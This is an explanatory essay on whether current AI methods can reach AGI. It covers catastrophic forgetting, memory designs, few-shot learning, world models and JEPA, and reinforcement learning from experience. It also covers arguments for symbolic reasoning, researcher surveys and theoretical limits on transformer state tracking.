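*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, is mostly about what might follow AGI, but it also takes a position on how to reach it. It describes the current paradigm as training large transformers on human data, adjusting them with further stages such as reinforcement learning, and then freezing the weights. When people use the models, chains of thought, retrieved documents and outside tools add to what the frozen network can do. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that all this is insufficient for human-level AGI. They cite no survey to support this, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disagrees; he has said that text models will go to AGI.

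They sort the possible remedies into evolutions and paradigm shifts. Evolutions, some of which they expect to be necessary for AGI, are additions that many researchers are already testing on the largest models, including near-unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and training in interactive environments. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes, such as an entirely new architecture or a different way of adjusting the weights. They think these shifts would probably come only if the evolutions stopped producing gains, and that nobody can usefully forecast them.

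Genewein and colleagues don't dismiss scaling. They estimate that each year better hardware multiplies the computation available per dollar by 1.5, growing investment multiplies total computation by another 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Algorithms account for nearly half of this growth, measured in orders of magnitude. They add that most of the algorithmic gain has come from many small changes and very little from rare breakthroughs like the transformer. This supports the view that the missing abilities will arrive as additions to present systems, though small changes may not be enough for continual learning.

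They also qualify a popular argument for scaling, which holds that intelligence is essentially a kind of search, so more computation must mean more intelligence. They point out that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, and that even in chess the progress came from searching more efficiently. A person or an AI system has to find the more efficient method.

### Why networks forget

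A deployed model can use what a user tells it for as long as the text stays in its context window, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on each day's conversations, but training on new material tends to damage what a network has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to single digits, then lost this ability while learning to add two.

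A network with two weights can show why learning a new task may erase an old one. Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. Its first task is to answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent brings both to 1. Its second task is to answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). The second input is zero, so *w*₂ doesn't affect the error, and training changes only *w*₁, raising it to 3. The network now gets the new task right but answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training didn't find them because the old task no longer contributed to the error.

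If engineers mix the old examples in with the new, gradient descent does reach 3 and −1. This method, called replay, works well, but they have to keep the old data and train on it again, which takes more computation the more the network has learned. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Their method estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and adds a penalty for moving the important ones. It allowed one network to learn several Atari games in succession. In the two-weight example, however, it gives only a compromise. If the penalty counts as much as the new error, *w*₁ stops at 2 and both answers are wrong by one. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't take into account that lowering *w*₂ would make up for raising *w*₁.

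One of the best recent results comes from Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They gave a language model a layer with a very large number of memory slots, where each token reads only a few. To teach the model new facts, they trained only the slots that those facts used much more heavily than ordinary text did. This cut the model's score on a separate set of factual questions by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary training that taught it the same amount of new knowledge.

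This is a large improvement, but if every round of learning caused the same 11% loss, the model would keep less than a third of its original score after ten rounds. The experiment also tested only short facts in a small model. Facts are probably the easy case because they can be stored separately, whereas a skill such as negotiating draws on much of what a person knows. *RL's Razor* (2025) offers some encouragement for skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples, even when the model learns the new task equally well. They argue that practising on its own attempts keeps a model closer to its earlier behavior.

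Besides retaining what it already knew, an AGI that learned on the job would have to decide which new experiences to keep and avoid absorbing users' mistakes or lies. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's best past work on this problem was AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and related systems. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and he admitted that nobody had yet solved the problem for foundation models in the real world.

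### Memory outside the weights

Vinyals thinks memory doesn't have to go into the weights at all. In *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, he argued that something like a file system, which the model reads and writes, is more practical for a company with a great many users. Rough arithmetic supports him. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so personal copies for a million users would take up 200 million gigabytes. A server also could no longer run many people's requests through the same weights together. A file of notes might take up one megabyte per user, and the user could open and correct it.

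The founders of a start-up called Engram are betting on the opposite. They want to train a team's knowledge into the model, so that it knows a company the way an employee of several years does, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. One of them is Jessy Lin, who led the sparse-memory experiment. Methods like hers weaken the storage argument against personal weights, because each user would need only the few slots that had changed. Another good argument for weights is that a file can hold only what somebody managed to put into words, and the judgement a lawyer acquires from a hundred negotiations is much harder to write down than a client's preference for short emails.

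Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied for the scaling side in a February 2026 interview with Patel, saying that continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier. He argued that models already learn from whatever is in their context, that a million tokens amounts to days of human reading, and that longer contexts are a matter of engineering. A million tokens takes about 50 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Models have also become better at using long contexts. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, scored 76% on a test of finding the right one of several nearly identical passages hidden in a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model released four months earlier, had scored 18.5%.

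These are the company's own figures, and finding a passage is easier than acquiring a skill from it. Still, the reply is strong for any job that a newcomer could do after a week with the right documents, which includes much paid work. It is weaker for work at which people keep improving for years. Fifty hours of reading is a small part of a career, so the model would have to condense the rest into notes and would lose whatever they left out. Long texts also require a lot of computation, because doubling the text quadruples the comparisons that attention makes between tokens. Genewein and colleagues mention designs such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and systems that retrieve a few relevant documents when the model needs them.

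Some memory designs fall between a context window and permanent weights. *Titans* (2025), by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google, added to a transformer a small memory network whose weights change while the model reads. Tokens that the memory predicted badly change it more, and older contents gradually fade. The model could find information in texts of more than two million tokens. This is close to the missing middle layer that Legg described, although *Titans* tested it only in models with fewer than a billion parameters. If it worked at full scale, it would narrow the disagreement between Vinyals and the founders of Engram.

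### Learning from few examples

People also need much less practice than machines. *Transformer*'s reporter passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, the reporter would have driven 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 100,000 times as far. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II, first trained on 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes each, that is about 18.5 years of continuous play, according to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

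Such comparisons exaggerate the gap, because a learner driver has already spent 16 or more years watching objects move, with eyes and reflexes shaped by evolution. On this view, training a foundation model corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and we should count only the examples the model needs afterwards. But Sutskever told Patel that evolution could have prepared people for seeing and moving, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which people also learn quickly. He infers that human brains have a better general method of learning, which researchers might discover.

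Language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3 could often continue a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Training text is full of lists, tables and repeated formats, so a network predicts it better if it learns to spot and extend patterns. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and reported that the model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

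In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) then examined which materials had helped. With the smaller models they tested, almost all the benefit came from the book's example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar. This matters for AGI because explanations let people learn from fewer examples. A new employee who hears once why a rule exists can apply it to cases nobody has shown her.

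Another approach is to train briefly on the examples. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, adjusted a model's weights for each task before it answered. On a collection of difficult reasoning tasks with ten examples each, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. Each adjustment applied to only one task, which avoids forgetting but also means the model kept nothing it learned. An assistant that learns on the job would need few-example learning and continual learning at the same time, although they appear as separate items on Hassabis's and Karpathy's lists.

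### World models and LeCun's alternative

A world model predicts how a situation will change, so a system with one can try out an action in the model before risking it in reality. This lets the system learn from fewer examples and makes long plans possible. Hassabis thinks AGI will need to understand the physical world. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that planning in images as well as text is "almost certainly going to be needed". He had a product to promote, since Google had just released Gemini Omni, a video model it presents as a step in this direction.

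The research results are impressive but narrow. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap at DeepMind trained a network on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then let an agent practise entirely inside the network's predictions. The agent was the first to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the real game. Small errors in such predictions add up over a long plan, and the agent succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

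Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would build AI on world models, with language models as at most an accessory. He has said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", according to Transformer, and he now works on world models at his own company, AMI Labs. He objects to what language and video models learn to predict. In a film of a tree on a windy day, no network can predict where each leaf will go, yet a model that must produce every pixel uses much of its capacity trying.

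LeCun's design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each part of a video into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network receives the description of the visible part and predicts the description of a hidden part. Training reduces the distance between the predicted description and the actual one, so the encoder can describe a tree without describing its leaves. The encoder could also give everything the same description, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. In Meta's versions, a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly supplies the target descriptions, and in practice this is enough to prevent the problem.

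Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta tested the idea on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained the system on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, so that it could also predict the effects of the arm's movements. To act, it predicts the outcomes of many possible movements and chooses those whose outcome comes closest to the description of a goal picture. It carries out the first movement, looks again and repeats. In laboratories it had never seen, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. The researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, and planning each movement took about 16 seconds.

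Moving a cup is far from AGI, and V-JEPA 2 can't write an essay. LeCun would reply that essays are the wrong test. According to The Decoder, he thinks people show intelligence by solving new problems without prior training, and that language models therefore have no intelligence. Hassabis told Bloomberg in January that it is "clearly wrong" to call transformers a dead end, according to Stellar Moments. The evidence so far supports Hassabis, though nobody has yet spent a comparable amount on JEPA. Language models have kept improving on a wide range of work, while world models, according to Transformer, remain limited to fairly short and specific tasks.

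LeCun's encoder and predictor are both neural networks trained by gradient descent. The system chooses among possible movements with a search procedure that people wrote, as AlphaGo does when choosing moves, but it has no rules about cups. A person can therefore think that language models will never lead to AGI and still expect deep learning to get there. Whether LeCun's plan would count as a paradigm shift depends on which DeepMind document one uses. Learning plus search falls well within the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues defined it in 2025, but Genewein and colleagues give explicit world models as a possible example of a paradigm shift.

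### Learning from experience instead of human text

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to change where a system's knowledge comes from. Their argument goes back to *Reward Is Enough* (2021), which they wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. It hypothesises that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and judge what other squirrels will do. Nobody has to specify perception or memory as separate goals, because both help the squirrel eat.

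In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton apply this to present systems. A language model learns from text that people wrote, then from people's ratings of its answers. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn mostly from what happens when they act, over months or years of continuous experience. One example is a health assistant that would track a user's sleep and activity through a watch and adjust its advice according to the results. The reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate, and the user's comments would determine how much each measurement counts.

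They say human data limits how capable a model can become, because it doesn't include discoveries nobody has made, and because people who rate answers without seeing the consequences will mark down good ideas they don't recognise. They suggest that a model trained on the human thought of 300 years ago would reason about physics in Newton's terms, and could get beyond them only by making predictions, running experiments and observing the results. Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof assistant.

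Genewein and colleagues point to another weakness of learning to act from other people's records. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and the training text describes an expert who knows which one and always opens it. A model trained on this text learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself with no information about where the prize is, it picks at random. It then treats its own choice as evidence that the prize must be in that box, so it is always confident, even though it is wrong half the time. More text about experts would not correct this error, but practice quickly would, because the training data would then include the empty boxes the model had opened.

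Critics have raised several objections to *Reward Is Enough*. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some goals cannot be turned into a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and should pull the same side in both. If the rewards are L₁ and R₁ in one room and L₂ and R₂ in the other, then L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ must each be larger than both L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible, because the two good totals have the same sum as the two bad totals. A designer can solve the problem by letting the reward depend on what the agent did in the previous room, so the proof doesn't refute *Reward Is Enough*, which shares two authors with Abel and Dabney's paper. But it does show that writing down a suitable reward is harder than the squirrel example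 suggests.

Karpathy objects that reward carries very little information. A model may produce thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Training strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns the model recovered from. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Vinyals adds that language models are short of data in a way that game-playing systems never were. A computer can play millions of games of Go overnight, but it can't run millions of health programmes, and a user would stop using a health assistant long before it had even a hundred failures to learn from. Hassabis made a similar point in his conversation with Amodei about sciences where someone has to test each prediction by experiment.

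Human text may also limit AI systems less than Silver and Sutton suggest. Genewein and colleagues list among recent achievements hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system produced in a single batch, many of them with computer-checkable proofs. Present systems begin with human text, as AlphaProof began with human proofs, but they can add results that were not in it. This is true at least in mathematics, where a proof assistant supplies reliable rewards at almost no cost. The disagreement with Silver and Sutton is then mostly about how much systems should learn from human data and how much from rewards, and about what could replace the proof assistant in medicine, law or management.

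## The case for building in symbolic reasoning

AlphaProof learned mathematics by trial and error, but the proof assistant that checked its attempts is a symbolic program written by people. Some researchers think an AGI will need similar symbolic machinery for its own reasoning, because training can't be relied on to produce a substitute. Their argument predates modern deep learning and is about how a system handles new cases. A program containing the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent applies it to every family, while a trained network does so only if training happened to produce something equivalent to the rule.

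### Why nobody understands only half of "John loves Mary"

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Similarly, English speakers who understand one of these sentences understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that a theory of the mind must explain it.

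A symbolic system builds the thought that John loves Mary from three parts, as loves(John, Mary). Because it has those parts and a way of combining them, it can also build loves(Mary, John). A neural network may represent the whole thought as a pattern of numbers in which no part stands for John. If so, the fact that it can represent John loving Mary is no reason to expect that it can also represent Mary loving John.

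An older argument for symbols held that people can understand endlessly many sentences, so they must build them from parts. No one lives long enough to demonstrate that ability, so the argument from systematicity is a better starting point. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains that this argument assumes only that people's abilities don't come in isolated fragments, which anyone can check.

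Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could memorise the list, which is probably the most efficient method for so small a language. But a memorised list could contain any of the 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of these sentences, so memorisation wouldn't explain why every speaker had all four. A rule that allows any name on either side of R would explain it, because the rule generates all four.

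The difference grows quickly with vocabulary. A hundred names and ten verbs make 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 sentences of this form. A symbolic program needs the 110 words and one rule, while a learner that treated every sentence separately would need evidence about each one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's critics have pointed out that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa showed that a machine can compute with separate symbols for John, Mary and loves and still lack any systematic relation between the thoughts it can represent. For example, a programmer could add a condition that John may appear only before the verb. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that such systems are possible but reply that the extra condition makes the program more complicated. A symbolic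 system is systematic by default, unless someone deliberately prevents it.

I think this reply is correct within its limits, but it changes a claim about what networks can do into one about what they can do easily.

 Smolensky, who defended networks in the 1980s, agreed that systematicity takes ingenuity to achieve in them, and he proposed a way to do it. If a network represents a sentence by adding up the numbers for its words, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" come out the same. Smolensky's method multiplies the numbers for each person by the numbers for that person's role before adding. In the simplest case this gives a grid with a row for each person and a column for each role:

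| | Lover | Loved |
|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 |
| Mary | 0 | 1 |

For "Mary loves John", the ones go in the other two cells, so the network can tell the sentences apart and still use the same numbers for John in both. But either the designer has to supply this arrangement or the network has to learn it in training.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, much as transistors implement a word processor, but they denied that the network would then explain how the mind reasons. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise treats their challenge as one about how a system represents things, which good behaviour alone doesn't settle. Most definitions of AGI, however, are based on behaviour. If training produced a network that worked like a symbolic program inside, OpenAI's method could lead to AGI even if Fodor and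 Pylyshyn were right about the mind.

### Rules that hold for every instance

Marcus turned this argument about minds into one about engineering. His case rests on variables, such as the letters X, Y and Z in the grandparent rule. His *Deep Learning* (2018) uses an invented word to illustrate how easily people acquire such rules: a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition once can work out whether they have a schmister and infer that their parents probably no longer do.

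He also cites his own experiments with seven-month-old babies, who picked up abstract patterns from two minutes of made-up speech. Babies who had heard sequences such as "ga ti ga" reacted differently to new syllables depending on whether the syllables followed the same pattern. Because the syllables were new, the babies must have learned something about the pattern itself.

Marcus's clearest example of a network failing to generalize a rule comes from his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The task is to copy a binary number, and every training example is even, so it ends in 0. People who see 1010 → 1010 and 0110 → 0110 expect 1111 to give 1111, but a simple network answers 1110.

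Gradient descent causes this failure. Suppose each output digit is a weighted sum of the four input digits. For each training example, gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last input digit is always 0 in training, so its weights never change. The network also learns to output 0 as the last digit, because that was always the correct answer. When a 1 appears in the last place of the input, the network has no trained weight to carry it to the output.

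The rules "copy the first three digits and write 0" and "copy the number" fit the training examples equally well. People prefer the second because it is simpler to state with a variable, and the network has no variables.

A designer can fix this by making the network use the same weight for every digit. Practice on the first three digits then also trains the fourth. Convolutional networks, which process images, do something similar. Marcus describes them as having a built-in assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text. Marcus could say that people have supplied part of the variable by hand here. But the result is still a network of trained weights, so it counts as deep learning on the all-neural reading. The disagreement is then about how much such structure people must add, and whether it eventually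 amounts to a symbolic system.

Some of Marcus's evidence is dated. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, but in 2020 Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could use an invented word sensibly in a sentence after reading its definition. He also cited a 2017 experiment in which adding one irrelevant sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models from 75% to 36%. Those models were far smaller than today's. His underlying worry was that a network may handle familiar instances of a rule without learning the rule, and that worry doesn't depend on either example. He wanted to keep deep learning but argued that AGI would require other techniques alongside it.

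### Chollet's search for short programs

François Chollet, who wrote the neural-network library Keras, proposes adding program synthesis, in which a computer solves a task by searching for a short program that reproduces the examples. He favours this approach because of how he defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. On this definition, a system that needs a million examples to master a simple task isn't very intelligent, however high its final score.

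The search takes in a few pairs of inputs and outputs, together with a language of building blocks. Suppose the blocks include "reverse the list", "sort it" and "double every number", and the examples are:

- [3, 1, 2] → [4, 2, 6]
- [5, 8] → [16, 10]

No single block produces both outputs, so the search goes on to two-step programs and finds "reverse the list, then double every number", which works on a list of any length. A program that stored both answers and looked them up would get longer with every example and fail on any new list. The search rules it out by preferring short programs.

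A short program that fits a few examples is also unlikely to fit them by luck, because there aren't many short programs. With 100 building blocks, there are 100³, or one million, three-step programs. Suppose a wrong program has a one in 1,000 chance of matching any given example, independently of the other examples. About 1,000 wrong programs will match the first example, and about one will match the first two. The chance that any wrong program matches all three is roughly one in 1,000. So if a three-step program fits three examples, it is very probably the right one.

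Finding a longer program takes only a few more examples but vastly more searching. With 100 choices for each step, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, programs of ten steps. Eight examples would be enough to eliminate almost all the wrong ones, but a computer testing a million programs a second would take about three million years to go through them. Program synthesis therefore needs little data but a lot of computation. Deep learning usually needs a great many examples, but it uses gradient descent to work out which way to adjust each weight, so it doesn't have to try the possibilities one by one.

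Chollet wants to combine these strengths by training a network to guide the search. The network predicts from the examples which blocks are likely to be useful, much as a programmer might by intuition. If it narrows 100 options to five at each step, only about 9.8 million ten-step programs remain, and the computer can test them in ten seconds. But the network may discard a block the solution needs. If it keeps the right block 95% of the time at each step, it keeps all ten in about 60% of cases, and in the rest the computer has to widen the search. The computer runs every candidate program on the examples, so most bad predictions waste time but don't produce a wrong answer.

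Chollet also wants the system to save useful programs as new building blocks. If seven of the ten steps form a routine it has already saved, it has to choose only four blocks, the routine and the three remaining steps. With 101 blocks to choose from each time, there are about 104 million candidates, which the system can search in under two minutes even without a neural network. In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop announced a company, Ndea, to pursue this combination of program synthesis and deep learning.

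The proposal works best on tasks that a short program can solve. Nobody knows a short program that recognises a cat or judges whether an apology is sincere, which is why Chollet leaves perception and intuition to networks. Somebody must also choose the first building blocks, and a poor choice can turn a three-step solution into a thirty-step one. Supporters of deep learning can reply that a language model already writes programs in a general-purpose language and could learn to do the searching itself in its chain of thought. Chollet's argument shows that some form of search over short programs is valuable, but not that people have to build it in.

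### A claim that training can never be enough

Dong, Jamnik and Liò make a stronger claim in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026). Their test case is the syllogism, an argument with two premises, a conclusion and three terms. For example, "some lawyers are presidents" and "no presidents are scientists" together imply that some lawyers are not scientists. Of the 256 forms of syllogism, 24 are valid. To reach what they call the symbolic level, a system must recognise every valid form and construct a counterexample to every invalid one.

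They support their claim with two arguments and four experiments, but don't formally prove it. One argument is about how a language model chooses words. If all A are B and all B are C, then "all A are C" and "some A are C" both follow (assuming that some A exist). But the probabilities of the possible next words must add up to one, so a model completing the sentence can't give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%. This is true but irrelevant, because a model can answer yes to both conclusions when asked about each separately.

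Dong, Jamnik and Liò also argue that learning to recognise things conflicts with learning to deduce. A good image network fills in the hidden part of an object, but a reasoner must not add anything to the premises. Similarly, language models tend to accept believable conclusions whether or not the premises support them. The conflict is real, but their argument doesn't show that further training can't resolve it.

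In one experiment, Dong, Jamnik and Liò gave OpenAI's GPT-5 all 256 forms of syllogism, with ordinary words, compound words, single letters or long random strings as the terms. GPT-5 judged 98% to 100% of the syllogisms correctly, depending on the kind of term, but explained only 90% to 93% correctly. With random strings, it made no wrong judgements but gave 25 faulty explanations. The researchers conclude that the explanations can never become as reliable as the judgements, because training stops at 100% accuracy.

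That doesn't follow, because a language model's error depends on the probability it gives to the right answer, as the first section described. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% may always choose it, but its error is still 0.51, so training can continue. Developers can also reward correct explanations directly.

The remaining experiments use Euler Net, a much smaller network that processes syllogisms as pictures of overlapping circles. It scored 99.8% on test pictures like those in its training data, but 56% on circles with random sizes and positions. Dong, Jamnik and Liò repeatedly retrained it on its mistakes, which raised the score to 97.8%. On new syllogisms built from a dictionary's categories, the retrained network scored 76%. When they trained it to reject pictures with a missing circle, it sometimes treated a half-circle as a whole one. They argue that training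 on half-circles would only create new borderline cases. This is good evidence that a method can score well on a test and still be fragile, but results from one small image network can't establish a limit for every system that learns from data.

In their paper's only sentence on chain of thought, Dong, Jamnik and Liò say it helps by splitting long arguments into steps but doesn't improve a single step such as a syllogism. They ran no experiment to test this, and GPT-5 can write out intermediate steps before answering. A syllogism can also be split into steps. Its three groups create seven possible regions, such as lawyers who are presidents but not scientists, and its validity depends only on which regions are empty. A model could in principle write out all 128 combinations of empty and occupied regions and check them. The paper's conclusion therefore doesn't extend to models that reason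 in text.

Their alternative is also a neural network. It searches for an arrangement of spheres that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If no arrangement works, the syllogism is valid. The network needs no training data because its designers built the method into it. So even if their claim were correct, it would count against learning from data rather than against neural networks themselves.

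AGI also may not need reasoning at the symbolic level, since people don't have it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds that networks still combine familiar parts less well than people do, but that the gap is smaller than ever and people also depart from strict rules. A better reason to want exact reasoning is that small error rates compound over long arguments, like the 50-step task described earlier. People face the same problem and deal with it by checking their work and using formal methods.

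### How many researchers share the doubt

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun, who had said that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. The survey question was broader than his remark, since "current AI approaches" could include much more than language models, and respondents had to decide for themselves what the phrase covered.

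The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a company. About 20% were students. Respondents chose whether to take part and which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and 31% answered those about robots and other embodied systems. The result is therefore good evidence that doubt was common among academic researchers in early 2025, but it doesn't measure the views of the whole field, and it predates the models of the past year and a half.

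Someone who rejects scaling may also reject symbolic reasoning. LeCun, for example, proposes neural networks with a planning procedure around them. According to The Decoder, the AAAI report pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and episodic memory, which closely resemble the gaps that Hassabis and Legg describe.

AAAI asked separately about symbolic techniques, and 61.8% of those who answered thought these would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. If everyone who took the reasoning questions answered this one, that is about 160 people, or a third of the full sample. "Half" is also hard to define here, since a system might do nearly all its computation in a neural network and still depend on a small rule engine for every conclusion. Only 37.4% considered guaranteed correctness a requirement for calling something reasoning, so many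 of those who thought symbolic techniques were necessary may have had some other purpose in mind.

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, shortly before GPT-3 was released, to try to find out why they disagree about deep learning. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest included philosophers, neuroscientists, psychologists and mathematicians. In interviews lasting 30 to 60 minutes, she asked what might prevent deep learning from matching average adults on the mental abilities that economically relevant work requires. She chose people for the variety of their views, so her results can't show how common any view was.

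The interviews produced a list of 40 limitations, some of which overlap. Cremer then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support opposite conclusions, and found five:

- whether networks form abstract representations effectively
- whether their ability to generalise is a reason for optimism
- whether they can, and need to, build causal models that explain their surroundings
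- whether planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough
- whether deep learning can learn by intervening in the real world, and whether it has to

Researchers have since tested all five to some extent. They have studied abstraction and generalisation the most, because they can train a network on some combinations and test it on others. The results on planning are mixed. DeepSeek's model learned to reason at greater length without being rewarded for it, which supports the optimists, but DeepMind's Minecraft agent rarely completed its long plans. On intervention, V-JEPA 2's success with a robot arm suggests that a little experience of acting helps a great deal with simple movements. It is unknown whether that holds for harder skills.

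Causal models are the hardest of the five to test. A language model is trained on many explanations of what causes what, so it can answer many causal questions correctly without having worked out the causes itself. Cremer suggested that pessimists should set the tasks that would change their minds and optimists should try to solve them with deep learning. Systematicity suits this approach because an experimenter can train a network on "John loves Mary" and hold back "Mary loves John" for testing.

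## Whether neural networks can learn symbolic reasoning

A neural network can reason by rule only if some setting of its weights carries out the rule, training finds that setting, and the result still works on problems longer or less familiar than those in the training data. Both sides of the debate often cite evidence about one of these conditions as if it settled all three. Theorems now cover much of what the weights can represent, but researchers mostly need experiments to find out whether training finds the right weights and how far the learned procedure generalizes.

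### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Suppose someone lines up five cups, labelled A to E, and swaps the cups in two positions at a time. Swapping positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4 changes the order from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, and finally CDEBA. A spectator can follow the swaps by keeping the current order in mind. A transformer that must answer as soon as it has read the list of swaps processes them all at once, through the same number of layers however long the list is, without keeping a running record of the order.

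Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that this limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the network, measured in bits, grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. A circuit of fixed depth can then reproduce anything the transformer does. Each gate in the circuit can take any number of inputs and test whether at least some threshold number of them are on. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a large enough team could finish in a fixed number of rounds, with everyone working at the same time.

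The limit does no harm with two cups, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a shallow circuit can count all the swaps at once. More complicated shortcuts exist for three and four cups, but nobody knows of one for five. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though no one has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly in one pass for every list of swaps, however much data it is trained on.

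Tracking shuffled cups has the same structure as running a Python program, following a chess game in some notations, or remembering who owns what in a long story. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other state-tracking task in this family can be converted into tracking permutations of five objects. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following five or more shuffled objects in a video is at least as hard.

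The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it concerns lists of unlimited length. Five cups have only 5! = 120 possible orders, so any run of swaps, however long, amounts to one of 120 rearrangements. A table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries could list the combined effect of every possible pair of neighbouring runs. Merging runs in pairs reduces 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds, and a million swaps in twenty. A network that managed one round per layer could therefore handle 1,000 swaps with about ten layers, and large language models have dozens. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their negative results apply only to large enough inputs.

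In practice, training fails sooner than the theorem requires. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to compose such rearrangements. A simple recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries its state forward, learned to do it with a single layer. They also proved that the one-pass limit applies to Mamba, the design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A small change to this kind of network, which lets each input alter how the network updates its state, removed the limit and let it learn the task with one layer. The modified network is still entirely neural, but whether the change would work in a large language model is an open question.

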